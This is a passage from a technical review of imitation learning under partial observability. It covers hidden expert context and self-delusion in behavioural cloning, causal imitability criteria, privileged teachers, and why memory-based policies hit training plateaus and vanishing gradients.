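Cutting pauses in the middle of a task is riskier. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports that pauses and small movements in expert data often occur at critical moments that require precision. Removing the pause at the drawer might teach the robot to pull before it has a firm grip.

Habits also vary between people. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), four operators' pause rates ranged from 2 to 11 per cent on one task and 0 to 9 per cent on another. Running the test separately for each operator is therefore useful. A gap for only one operator is probably a habit, while a gap at the same point for all of them is a reason to look for a hidden fact.

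Zeng and colleagues note that keeping only successful episodes may make a memoryless expert look non-Markovian. With a time limit, for example, an episode that started slowly stays in the dataset only if the rest went quickly. They expected the effect to be small in their data because their experts succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Losing track of the stage

How much history a policy needs can depend on how the robot handles an object. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated tasks. In both, an object starts on one of two sides, and the robot moves it to the centre, withdraws to a neutral position and then returns the object to the side it came from. The robot pushes a block in one task and grasps a brick in the other.

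Full success requires the robot to remember which side the object started on. An easier measure is how often the robot returned the object to either side, which does not require remembering the original one. By this measure, policies with a context length of 4 or 8 steps did well at pushing but poorly at grasping. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 12 to 48 did not help with grasping.

They attribute the difference to what the robot can see. The pusher has to be on the opposite side of the block from the direction of travel, so its position shows whether the block is on its way to the centre or on its way back. A grasp looks much the same in both stages. In the grasping rollouts, a policy with a context length of 4 kept switching between stages, for example between moving to the centre and returning to the neutral position. The resulting jittery movements took the robot into unfamiliar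 states, where it collided with things and missed grasps it could otherwise have made, so a failure of memory can be mistaken for poor motor control.

This explanation comes from watching rollouts, and the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, people operated the robot for the pushing demonstrations, while a program generated the grasping ones. The predictability test can check the explanation. If it is correct, then around the grasps and releases, the expert's action should be much easier to predict from a long window than from a short one, and the difference should be smaller at the corresponding points in the pushing task.

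### Better prediction does not guarantee better behaviour

A lower held-out error shows that history helps predict the expert's action, but a policy that uses the history may still do badly in rollouts. Agarwal and colleagues trained one of their network designs on 50 demonstrations of a simulated task called "square". As they increased the context length, the validation loss generally fell, but so did the success rate. They trained only once per setting and warn that the results may be noisy.

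The size of the gap also poorly predicts how much a policy will improve. For each Libero-90 task, Lazzati and colleagues measured how much the best delayed observation improved prediction over the current one, and found little correlation with the gain in success rate from executing ten actions at a time instead of one. On several tasks, the delayed observation hardly improved prediction, but executing ten actions at a time raised the success rate considerably. They attribute part of that gain to smaller compounding errors, which a test on expert demonstrations cannot measure.

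A longer history may not help even when a task clearly depends on the past. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared policies with 2 and 16 steps of history on the bar-lifting task. Both succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time with weight positions that were in the demonstrations. With new positions, the longer history reduced success from 21.7 to 6.7 per cent. Sixteen steps cover only about 1.5 seconds of a 17-second episode, so the history may no longer have included the tilt when the robot chose its new grip. The demonstrations also included only three weight positions, which gave the policy little data for learning how the tilt relates to the right place to hold the bar.

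## When the expert knew something the learner cannot see

A longer memory can help a robot that has forgotten how a bar tilted, but it cannot supply information that the observations never contained. If only the expert can see the lamp in the junction task, the two kinds of episode look the same to the learner until the turn, and the loss at the turn cannot fall below ln 2 at any context length. Comparing predictors with different inputs would therefore show no benefit from history.

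Privileged information is information that the expert used but the learner never observes. A human driver, for example, hears horns that a car's cameras do not record. Engineers often create this mismatch deliberately by training an expert in a simulator, where it has access to the exact state, and then training a camera-only policy to imitate it.

### A guess mistaken for evidence

Let c stand for the hidden variable, or context. The loss is lowest when the policy mixes the expert's behaviour in the different contexts, weighted by how probable each context is:

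π(a_t | h_t) = Σ_c p(c | h_t) · π_E(a_t | c, h_t)

Here π_E is the expert's rule, and p(c | h_t) is the fraction of demonstrations with history h_t that had context c. As long as the history contains no information about c, the policy averages π_E over the contexts. Another problem arises once the history includes actions, because the expert chose them in the demonstrations but the learner chooses them in rollouts.

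Suppose the context is left or right with equal odds and stays the same for the whole episode. The expert knows the context and picks the matching action 95 per cent of the time. A hint about the context follows each action and is correct 80 per cent of the time. At the first step the cloned policy can only guess, going left with probability ½ · 0.95 + ½ · 0.05 = ½. Suppose it goes left and the hint then points right.

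| | Context left | Context right |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the expert goes left | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a hint for right | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Product of all three | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| Product without the expert's action | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the demonstrations, an expert who went left was nearly always in a left context. The cloned policy infers the context from its own guess in the same way, which gives a left context a probability of 0.095 / 0.115, or 0.83. But the guess was a coin toss, so the hint is the only evidence about the context. Given the hint alone, the probability is 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20.

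The error compounds because the cloned policy counts each of its steps to the left as 19 to 1 evidence for left, and each hint to the right as only 4 to 1 evidence against. It goes left again with probability 0.79, but the correct posterior would give 0.23. If it does go left and the second hint also points right, the probability it assigns to left rises to 0.96, whereas the two hints alone would give 0.06.

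The loss on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the failure in rollouts, because the past action is good evidence in the demonstrations. At the second step, the lowest reachable loss is 0.54 nats for a policy that receives only the hint and 0.30 nats for one that also receives the first action. Choosing the policy with the lower loss would therefore mean choosing the one that fails in rollouts.

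In this example, leaving past actions out of the input would fix the problem. A policy cloned from the hint alone goes right 77 per cent of the time after a hint for right. This doesn't work in general, because the policy needs its past actions if the meaning of a hint depends on what the agent has just tried. Observations can also reveal past actions even when they are left out of the input, for instance when a camera shows which way the arm has moved.

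### Conditioning and intervening

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error a self-delusion. Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, so every opened box in the recorded data contains a prize. A model fitted to these data predicts the expert's results perfectly. But if the model has to pick a box itself, it picks at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, when the correct probability is one half.

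The mistake is to condition on an action that was really an intervention. To condition on an action is to learn that it happened and to update one's beliefs about whatever might have caused it. To intervene is to set the action oneself, which cuts its connection to its usual causes. The action then provides evidence only through its effects. Statisticians write an intervention as do(a). With o for the observation that follows, the two updates are:

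P(c | a, o) ∝ P(c) · P(a | c) · P(o | c, a)

P(c | do(a), o) ∝ P(c) · P(o | c, a)

They differ only in the factor P(a | c), which is the row of 0.95 and 0.05 in the table. Whether to drop it depends on the causal order. If someone put the prize in a box after seeing which box the agent had chosen, the agent's choice would be evidence of where the prize was. A table of joint frequencies does not contain this order, so the modeller has to supply it.

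Ortega and colleagues also ran both updates on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and the expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6. They reported three runs of 20 pulls for each update. With conditioning, the learner found the best arm in one run, pulled the same wrong arm 19 times in another, and pulled a different wrong arm 14 times in the third. With intervening, the learner tried several arms in every run and then chose the best one for at least four of the last five pulls. Six short runs are only an illustration, but they show why it is worth checking rollouts for a policy that repeats its first choices whatever happens next.

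A network can learn the second update if its training histories contain its own actions. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the learner predicts the expert's next action, then samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the loss is the negative log-probability the learner assigned to that action. Because the learner chose its own action without knowing the context, that action is not evidence about the context, and training teaches the network not to treat it as evidence.

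Recorded demonstrations cannot supply this kind of training. If the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Even if the dataset contains every possible sequence, the learner cannot simply switch to a demonstration that begins with its own action, because that demonstration may come from a different context. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from demonstrations alone as an open problem that requires assumptions about the hidden variable.

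Asking the expert for labels during rollouts is also a standard way to correct drift, but here it is used for a different reason. A learner that could predict the expert's actions exactly would need little correction for drift, but the bias caused by a hidden context remains however large the network and the dataset are.

The effect is largest when observations are ambiguous and small when they quickly reveal the context, because they then outweigh whatever the policy infers from its own actions. The same argument applies to language models, which condition on their own generated text in the same way as on text from a person.

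### Contexts that become clear during the episode

A learner can work out many hidden contexts over time, as a driver on an unfamiliar road surface soon finds out how slippery it is. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies such cases with a contextual Markov decision process. Each episode starts with a random context, which stays fixed and can affect both the rewards and how states change. The expert chooses actions based on the state and the context, while the learner, which cannot see the context, uses the history of states and actions.

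The learner cannot match the expert at the first step, but it may be able to later. A problem is asymptotically realisable if some policy that uses the history has an imitation error that shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The fair comparison is then the average reward per step over a very long episode, where a few early mistakes have a negligible effect if the learner recovers.

Their main theorem bounds the long-run difference in average reward between expert and learner. It separates on-policy methods, which train on histories produced by the learner's own actions, from off-policy methods such as behavioural cloning, which train only on the expert's:

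- For on-policy methods with a queryable expert, the difference is at most the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by a constant for how much a single mistake can cost the expert to put right.
- For off-policy methods, it is at most the sum of the errors at all steps, including the early ones, plus a term for how far the history falls short of revealing the context.

If the late error goes to zero, so does the on-policy bound, but the off-policy bound may not, because its sum still includes the early errors. An upper bound alone does not prove that cloning fails, so the paper also shows that in some problems a cloned policy's error on the expert's histories goes to zero while its reward stays below the expert's by about the full sum.

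They illustrate this with a five-armed bandit similar to Ortega and colleagues' slot machine. After each pull, the learner is told whether the arm was correct, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. In one setting, the expert chooses the wrong arm 20 per cent of the time and the feedback is wrong 30 per cent of the time. After 2,000 pulls, the on-policy learner chose the correct arm 80 per cent of the time, as often as the expert. The off-policy learner stayed at 20 per cent because it picked an arm at random and kept pulling it.

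The odds explain why 2,000 rounds of feedback did not help. If the learner treats its own pull as the expert's, each pull counts 16 to 1 in favour of that arm over any other, while a negative answer counts only 7 to 3 against it. Both kinds of evidence accumulate, and the one that grows faster determines what the learner believes. This fits the sharp boundaries Swamy and colleagues found, where a small change in either error rate could turn an off-policy learner that matched the expert into one that never did. Failure was rarer when the expert was less accurate. If the expert chose at random, past actions would carry no information and the two updates would agree.

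These bandit learners computed their posteriors exactly, so the result is about the inference itself, not how well networks learn it. The tests with trained networks used simulated running robots that had to reach a hidden target speed. In one task the learner saw only whether it was above or below the target, and in another the target appeared at step 200. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps instead of the current one lowered its average return. DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, showed no such sharp drop, and by the end of the episode DAgger with history predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. Each result comes from four runs, and five steps is a short history.

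The theorem also requires that early mistakes be recoverable, and many robot tasks do not meet this condition. A bandit learner that pulls the wrong arm loses only one reward, but a robot that drops a glass while finding out how heavy it is cannot make up for the mistake later.

### When imitation is possible at all

A learner can sometimes do without the expert's privileged information. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a toy model in which a driver reacts to a horn that the learner cannot hear. The horn depends only on the cars in front, behind and to the side, so a learner with cameras in all three directions can work out what the driver heard and match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, the learner cannot score above 0.5 with any policy.

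*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for imitating a single action, using a causal diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. The expert's performance is imitable if the learner can compute, from the observed data, a policy that gives the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every model that fits the diagram. This is possible exactly when some set of variables Z, available to the learner before it acts, blocks every path between the action and the outcome that remains after the arrows leaving the action are deleted. The learner should then clone the expert's action given Z.

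A hidden influence on the expert is harmless if, once Z is known, it has no other connection to the outcome. Zhang and colleagues give the example of drones that record the positions and speeds of cars in traffic but not their tail lights. A driver reacts to the tail light of the car ahead, and that light also affects whether a given action is safe. In their binary version, the driver always scores 1 and a perfect clone of the recorded behaviour scores 0.5. If the light had affected the outcome only through the driver's choice, cloning would have worked.

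The criterion can also require the learner to ignore something it can see. In a second driving example, the learner could see whether a car to the left was braking. That car responded to the same tail light as the expert and to the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. Among recorded cases with the same braking, the expert's action was therefore correlated with the weather. A learner who cannot see the tail light cannot reproduce this correlation. The learner's distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.2937 (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) when the braking was an input, and by 0.0018 when it was not.

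When the learner takes several actions in a row, a later one can sometimes make up for an early guess. Suppose the learner must take its first action without knowing the context and then sees a variable that reveals it. If the first action affects the outcome only through the second, the learner can base the second on the new variable alone. Kumor and colleagues tested a diagram of this kind on 10,000 random models. The learner's performance differed from the expert's by an average of 0.04 per cent when it used the inputs their criterion selects, and by 0.26 per cent when it used everything it had observed, including its own first action.

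These criteria are strict because they require equal performance in every model that fits the diagram, while Swamy and colleagues require only equal average reward in the long run. They also require a correct diagram, which is hard to draw for a camera image and a human operator. Zhang and colleagues show that the observed probabilities sometimes make imitation possible where the diagram alone rules it out. For instance, if the action affects the outcome only through a variable the learner observes, the learner can choose a policy that gives that variable the same distribution as in the demonstrations.

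Noisy measurements are a milder form of the same problem. A doctor may judge how ill a patient is from signs that the learner sees only through an imprecise laboratory test. Cloning from the test result is reasonable as long as the test stays the same. Bo and Ghassami (2026) show in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* that cloning becomes biased when another hospital's equipment has different errors, and that more demonstrations from the first hospital do not remove the bias. Leaving out the test does not make the policy safe either, because the relation between the visible state and the hidden illness may also change.

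One proposed alternative is to target the action the expert would choose most often if one set the visible state to a given value and let the hidden variable vary as it does in the population. This target does not depend on the measuring equipment. Demonstrations are enough to estimate it if the previous state and the noisy measurement both carry enough information about the hidden variable and some further independence assumptions hold. In tests on intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, the resulting policy's error stayed stable when the measurements changed, while the error of cloning from the measurements rose sharply. However, the policy ignores the information the measurement carries about the individual patient. It also still depends on how common each value of the hidden variable is, so a hospital with much sicker patients could need a different policy.

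### When the expert is the wrong model

So far, we have judged the learner by whether it does as well as the expert. But an expert with privileged information may never show the learner how to gather the information it lacks. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) gives an example with two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, opening the other gives 0, and listening for the tiger reduces the reward by 0.1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. A learner that imitates the expert opens a door at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, but it would get 0.9 if it listened first and then opened the safe door.

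Training on the learner's own histories does not help here, because an expert who knows where the tiger is will label the next step "open the safe door" and never "listen", whatever the learner has done. In the bandit, by contrast, every pull produced feedback, even if it was not chosen to gain information.

Imitation can also give a suboptimal policy when the learner has no way to gather information. In a second version of the problem, the learner cannot listen, and opening the safe door earns 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. Cloning the expert again gives a random choice, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns 1 on average. The negative log-likelihood depends on how often the expert chose each door and not on the size of the rewards, so no amount of data would lead the learner to prefer the left door.

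### Teachers that the learner can follow

The learner therefore needs some information about rewards. One way to provide it is to imitate the expert only in part. Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, train the learner by reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, and subtract a penalty for differing from the expert:

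reward at each step = R(s, a) − α · D(π_E(s), π(h))

D measures how much the two action distributions differ. The weight α rises when the average difference is above a chosen target and falls when it is below. This lets the learner depart from the expert when doing so leads to more reward, for example to look for information. Once it has the information, its best action and the expert's usually agree, so the penalty is small.

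One of their tasks is to drive a car to a green flag that may be on either side. The learner can see which side only when it is near a blue flag, while the expert drives straight to the green one. Across six tasks, averaged over four runs, their method did considerably better on three than its closest competitor, which also mixes imitation with rewards, and about equally well on the rest. They argue that it did better on the tasks where the expert's behaviour suits the learner least. DAgger did well on a landing task in which the missing velocities could be inferred from a few recent observations. The main inconvenience of their method is that they had to search for the target difference for each task.

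Guided Policy Optimization changes the teacher instead. It trains a teacher with privileged information, called the guider, together with the learner, in a repeated cycle:

1. The guider acts in the simulator and collects episodes.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider.
3. The learner imitates the improved guider.
4. The guider moves back towards the learner's policy.

The second tiger problem shows why this works. The guider and learner both start by choosing at random. Because the left door gives a larger reward, the guider's preference for it when it is safe grows faster than its preference for the right door when that is safe. The learner cannot tell the two situations apart, so it copies the average, which now favours the left door. The guider then returns to that average and the cycle repeats until the learner always goes left. Li, Xie and Lu prove that, in an idealised version,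 each cycle has the same effect on the learner as a standard reinforcement-learning update. A variant in which the learner learns only by imitation also reached the best policy in both tiger problems.

The next experiments used simulated movement tasks, with velocities removed and noise added to the remaining observations. The two full versions of the method generally performed best. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well on only two of the tasks and got worse quickly as the noise increased. On 15 memory tasks, the method usually beat reinforcement learning alone, but not on some of the hardest. On those, the learner's network could not retain everything it needed, and if the guider was allowed to get too far ahead, the learner never caught up.

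A fixed teacher can still be the better choice when recent observations nearly determine the state. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of a privileged expert with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking and running tasks, giving the learner three recent observations. DAgger achieved the best return on all three tasks, and did so faster than reinforcement learning. Plain behavioural cloning did about as well on the easiest task but worse on the two harder ones.

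As they added more random noise to the robot's movements, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Longer histories sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger. Their theory suggests a reason. Suppose each observation identifies the state correctly except with a small probability δ. If the state changes predictably, the imitator can combine successive observations to identify it, and with enough history its total shortfall is of order δ, however long the episode. If the state changes at random, old observations lose their value. In the worst case, the difference between the expert's and the imitator's behaviour then grows in proportion to δ times the number of steps, however long the history.

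How much this matters depends on the expert. If two states are easy to confuse but the expert acts almost the same in both, confusing them does little harm. Song and colleagues therefore trained experts with different amounts of movement noise, then used DAgger to train learners to imitate each one in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise produced better learners than the expert trained at 0.2 did, by a large margin on one task and a small one on the other. The advantage disappeared when the environment had no noise.

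All these remedies need a simulator, a reward or an expert that can answer questions during training. Someone with only human demonstrations may have none of these, and the remaining option is to change how people record the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning reproduces the expert's performance if the learner observes everything that influenced the expert's choice. This condition nearly holds when the operator sees the scene only through the robot's own cameras. The operator will probably work more slowly, but also has to look before choosing, so the demonstrations will show the learner how to look.

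## Why the training loss stalls before the policy learns to remember

Training can also stall when the demonstrations contain everything the learner needs, as it did on some of the six memory tasks that Yue and colleagues used. In Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees ten commands and then must carry them out in order. In Hallway, it sees an object in the first room and must later enter the corridor that contains a matching one. In Ordering, it passes 18 objects and then must pick whichever of two came earlier. In Counting, it must choose a door based on whether an object has appeared an odd or even number of times. In Mystery Path, it must remember an invisible path from its failed attempts, and in Searing Spotlights, it must reach a key and a door after the lights go out.

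They compared a plain transformer with one that also had attention supervision, an extra loss that trains the network to attend to earlier steps annotated as relevant. They trained each version with at least five random seeds per task and tested every policy on 1,000 trials.

| Task | Plain transformer, success (%) | With attention supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem | 20.8 ± 42.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
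| Hallway | 53.2 ± 28.3 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Ordering | 59.4 ± 22.9 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
| Mystery Path | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.4 |
| Searing Spotlights | 62.2 ± 5.5 | 64.2 ± 3.4 |
| Counting | 6.0 ± 0.7 | 6.5 ± 0.4 |

The ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. On the first three tasks, the plain transformer did far worse than the supervised one, even though it trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data) and the supervised one for 300.

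### Runs that either succeed or fail

The interval for Mortar Mayhem extends below zero, so it can't be a range of plausible success rates. It is this wide because some runs were near-perfect and the others failed. Four runs at 0 per cent and one at 100 would give 20 ± 42.6, very close to the reported figure. The learning curves fit this reading. The loss in Mortar Mayhem has two plateaus, stretches of training in which it hardly falls, and only one plain run got past both. That run needed about 400 more epochs than the supervised runs, which all got past both within 50. The plain transformer also had two plateaus on Ordering, and one each on Hallway and Counting. Yue and colleagues do not fully understand which features of a task produce the plateaus.

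Larger samples of runs show the same split. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. The clusters remained when performance was measured by a continuous loss instead of the percentage of exactly correct answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

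An average success rate is therefore less informative for such experiments than the fraction of runs that succeed and how well those runs perform. Using too few seeds can also mislead. If one run in five succeeds, three runs will all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and researchers could wrongly conclude that the demonstrations lack the necessary information.

### A plateau from two parameters

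A very small model shows how the loss can stay flat when there is nothing wrong with the data. Suppose the policy for the junction task is a transformer that receives all 50 observations. Its attention gives each observation a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted average of their contents. Let s be the attention score of the lamp, and let the other 49 observations have a score of 0. The weight on the lamp is then

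a = e^s / (e^s + 49)

The lamp contributes +1 or −1 to the average, depending on its side, and the other observations contribute 0. A readout weight w turns the average into a preference for one direction. If the policy only has to choose between left and right, its loss at the junction is ln(1 + e^(−wa)), and the gradients are

∂loss/∂w = −a / (1 + e^(wa))

∂loss/∂s = −w · a(1 − a) / (1 + e^(wa))

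Training starts at w = 0 and s = 0, where a = 0.02. The gradient in s is exactly zero because, with w = 0, the readout does not use what attention retrieves, so attending more to the lamp does not yet reduce the loss. Improving the readout helps only slightly, with a gradient in w of −0.01, because 98 per cent of the attention is on observations that carry no information about the turn. Averaging the loss over all 50 steps of the episode divides the gradient in w by another 50, to −0.0002.

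With gradient descent on the junction loss alone, at a learning rate of 1, the loss takes about 120 updates to fall by a tenth and only about 15 more to fall to half its starting value. Progress speeds up because a larger w increases the gradient in s, and a larger s increases the gradient in w. After 100 updates, the attention on the lamp has doubled to 4 per cent, but the loss has fallen by less than 4 per cent. If the loss is averaged over the episode, these changes take 50 times as many updates.

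The length of the plateau also depends on the initial value of w. The loss reaches half of ln 2 after about 75 updates if w starts at 1, and after about 350 if it starts at −1. When the readout w is negative, the policy favours the wrong direction, so attending less to the lamp lowers the loss. The attention weight drops from 2.0 to 1.2 per cent before w changes sign, and then has to recover. Two runs that differ only in their random initial values can therefore leave the plateau at very different times, and if training stops after a fixed number of updates, one may succeed and the other fail.

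This is only an illustration, with two parameters instead of millions, but it shows that the loss can be flat without training having reached a local optimum, which is how Yue and colleagues describe the plateau. The gradient here is small, but its two components are never both zero, and training always leaves the plateau eventually. Some of their plain runs also left it, up to hundreds of epochs late, which suggests that at least some of their plateaus were slow regions of this kind.

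### How long the search takes

Experiments on small transformers support the idea that attention is the bottleneck. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The network quickly learned the first output, which was a copy of the first number. Its loss on the other outputs stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but its attention had been moving towards the right positions well before the drop.

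They then intervened on the attention during training. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 made it much longer. When they fixed the attention weights at their final values from a finished run and retrained the later layers, there was no significant plateau. Fixing the feedforward layers or the embeddings at their final values did not remove the plateau. These results agree only partly with the two-parameter model, in which a good readout would also help, though less than good attention. They are a reason to plot the attention on the relevant step as well as the loss when a policy has a suspected memory problem.

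Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, worked out how the length of the plateau depends on the task. Their input is a sequence of T random vectors with d components each, and the target is a linear function of one of the vectors. A simplified attention layer has to learn which vector matters and what the function is. Its training can be described by two quantities much like w and s, which both start at 0, and again the readout has to improve before attention can. In simulations, the length of the plateau was proportional to T^0.99 · d^0.49, so doubling the sequence length roughly doubled the plateau.

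They also trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a harder version, in which the relevant vector changed position and carried a marker. The plateau grew as T^0.80 · d^1.29. It was substantially longer with plain stochastic gradient descent than with the usual optimiser, Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. In another task, the network needed two attention layers to look up one of several pairs. The plateau grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. They suggest that the two layers slow each other down, as attention and readout do in the simpler task.

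Repeating the relevant item within the sequence shortens the plateau. If the lamp in the junction task stayed lit for five steps, the plateau would be about a fifth as long according to the simplified theory, or a little over a quarter as long using the exponent for full transformers. Showing the same relevant item in many different sequences also helped, but too much repetition led the network to learn rules that did not generalise.

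The lamp is also a weak signal compared with everything else the policy can learn. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) used sequences in which the next item depended on three groups of earlier positions, some with much more influence than others. At first, all the attention heads (separate attention patterns that a layer computes in parallel) learned the most influential group. Later, one head moved to the second group and another to the third. With less data, the model that did best on held-out sequences had completed fewer of these stages. By analogy, a cloned policy would first learn what predicts most of the expert's actions, and with few demonstrations it might start to overfit before it learned to use the lamp.

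### Gradients through time

A recurrent network faces an additional difficulty. It has no direct access to earlier observations and instead carries a state h_t of fixed size, which it updates at each step from the previous state and the new observation. To learn to store the lamp, it needs to know how the state at step 1 affects the loss at step 50. This involves the product

∂h_50/∂h_1 = ∂h_50/∂h_49 · ∂h_49/∂h_48 · … · ∂h_2/∂h_1

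which has 49 factors, each a matrix called a Jacobian. If every factor shrinks the signal to 0.9 of its size, 0.6 per cent of it is left at the lamp. If every factor enlarges it by 1.1, it arrives 107 times as large. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, credit a 1994 paper by Bengio, Simard and Frasconi with describing both problems, which they call vanishing and exploding gradients. Their remedy for explosion, gradient clipping, shrinks the gradient whenever it exceeds a set size. It cannot bring back a signal that has vanished.

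The usual answer to vanishing gradients is a gate. In an LSTM, a recurrent network designed for long memories, the memory cell follows

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

where c̃_t is the proposed new content, and the gates f_t and i_t control how much the cell keeps and how much it writes. If f_t stays at 0.99, the direct path through the cell still carries 61 per cent of the signal after 49 steps. But the network has to learn to keep the gate open, and Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, point out that the gradient for an early gate passes through the same long product of Jacobians.

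One experiment tested this with sequences in which only the first and last tokens mattered. The correct label depended on whether the two tokens were equal and on which of two pairs of symbols they came from. On long sequences, LSTMs and GRUs (a simpler gated design) fell to about 50 per cent accuracy, which is what a network gets by reading the last token and guessing the first. When 20 per cent of the training sequences had both tokens within the last ten positions, accuracy on the long sequences rose to roughly 90 per cent or more, averaged over 25 runs. An ungated network did not improve, even with a larger state. In a related test with short examples for only one pair of symbols, the gated networks also improved on the other pair, to between 70 and 85 per cent.

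In a failed GRU run on sequences of length 100, without short examples, the largest gradient that reached the first positions at any point in training was about 10⁻¹². In a successful run at the same length with short examples, it was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The failed run's training accuracy still rose to about 70 per cent, but its accuracy on new sequences stayed at chance. The model was apparently memorising individual examples, so a slowly falling training loss does not prove that a policy has learned to remember.

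The junction task is hard for such networks because the gap between lamp and turn is 49 steps in every demonstration. Recording some demonstrations in shorter corridors would supply the missing easy examples. A newer architecture may also help. Two recent recurrent architectures, Mamba and xLSTM, averaged above 80 per cent on a simpler version of Fan and colleagues' task without any short examples, though some runs still failed on the longer sequences.

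Long memories can be hard to learn even when gradients neither vanish nor explode. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, consider the simplest possible memory, h_{t+1} = λh_t + x_{t+1}, which retains information for longer as λ approaches 1. The same λ applies at every step, so the effects of a small change in it accumulate over more steps when the memory is longer. For inputs that are independent from step to step, the mean squared sensitivity of the state to λ is proportional to (1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³. Moving λ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by about 950, although the mean square of the state itself grows less than tenfold. The loss then curves very sharply in λ, and a learning rate that suits a short memory can be far too high for a long one. LSTMs and modern state-space models reduce the problem, partly because they rescale their inputs and parametrise λ so that its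 updates become smaller as it approaches 1.

More data helps only a little when the gradient shrinks quickly with distance. Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, studies how many training sequences are needed to distinguish the gradient from a distant event from noise. If f(ℓ) is the strength of the gradient over a gap of ℓ steps, the number grows as f(ℓ)^(−κ), where κ is 2 for Gaussian noise and larger for noise with frequent extreme values. Suppose f halves every ten steps. With κ = 2, each further ten steps then require four times as much data, so a 49-step dependency takes 256 times as many sequences as a 9-step one. An architecture in which f decays more slowly can therefore help more than any feasible increase in data.

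### When the expert's past actions remove the signal

The choice of inputs can also weaken the training signal for remembering. Language models usually train by teacher forcing, predicting each word from the true previous words rather than from their own output. A cloned policy that receives the expert's past actions trains the same way.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a task on which teacher-forced training fails completely. A graph has d arms that meet at a start node. The model receives the edges in random order, the start node, and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from start to goal. The first node after the start is hard to choose, because the model has to trace the right arm back from the goal. Every later node is easy under teacher forcing, because the model sees the true previous node and only has to look up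 the next edge.

The experimenters trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large and a Mamba network on up to 200,000 graphs. All of them learned the easy lookup but picked the first node at random from the d arms, so they found the right path about 1/d of the time. When given a random first node, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

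Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the lookup removes the supervision that the model needs for the hard choice. Before the model learns the lookup, every node on the path provides some information about how to trace an arm. Afterwards, only the loss at the first node is left, and the model can reduce it only by tracing the whole arm correctly. Training on the path in reverse order, which makes every step easy, greatly improved accuracy. Replacing the true past nodes with dummy tokens worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not fit even the training data.

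A small change to the junction task shows the same effect. Suppose that after turning, the agent has to repeat its choice of left or right for nine more steps to get through a heavy door. The lamp now determines ten actions. But a policy that receives past actions can predict the last nine from the first, so it needs to remember the lamp only to predict the first. If neither past actions nor observations revealed the first turn, the policy would need to remember the lamp to predict all ten. Much the same is true if it predicts the ten actions as a chunk, without conditioning each on the ones before it.

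Later work disputes how general the problem is. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails, even on a graph of nine nodes with fresh examples throughout training. But small changes made the task learnable by ordinary transformers. One was to hide or replace some of the past nodes during training, and another was to train the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path, not just predict the next one. Frydenlund concludes that the shortcut is not the only cause and that preventing it is not necessary. In this account, the model needs intermediate problems, such as tracing part of an arm, to build up to the full one. The changes worked less well on larger graphs.

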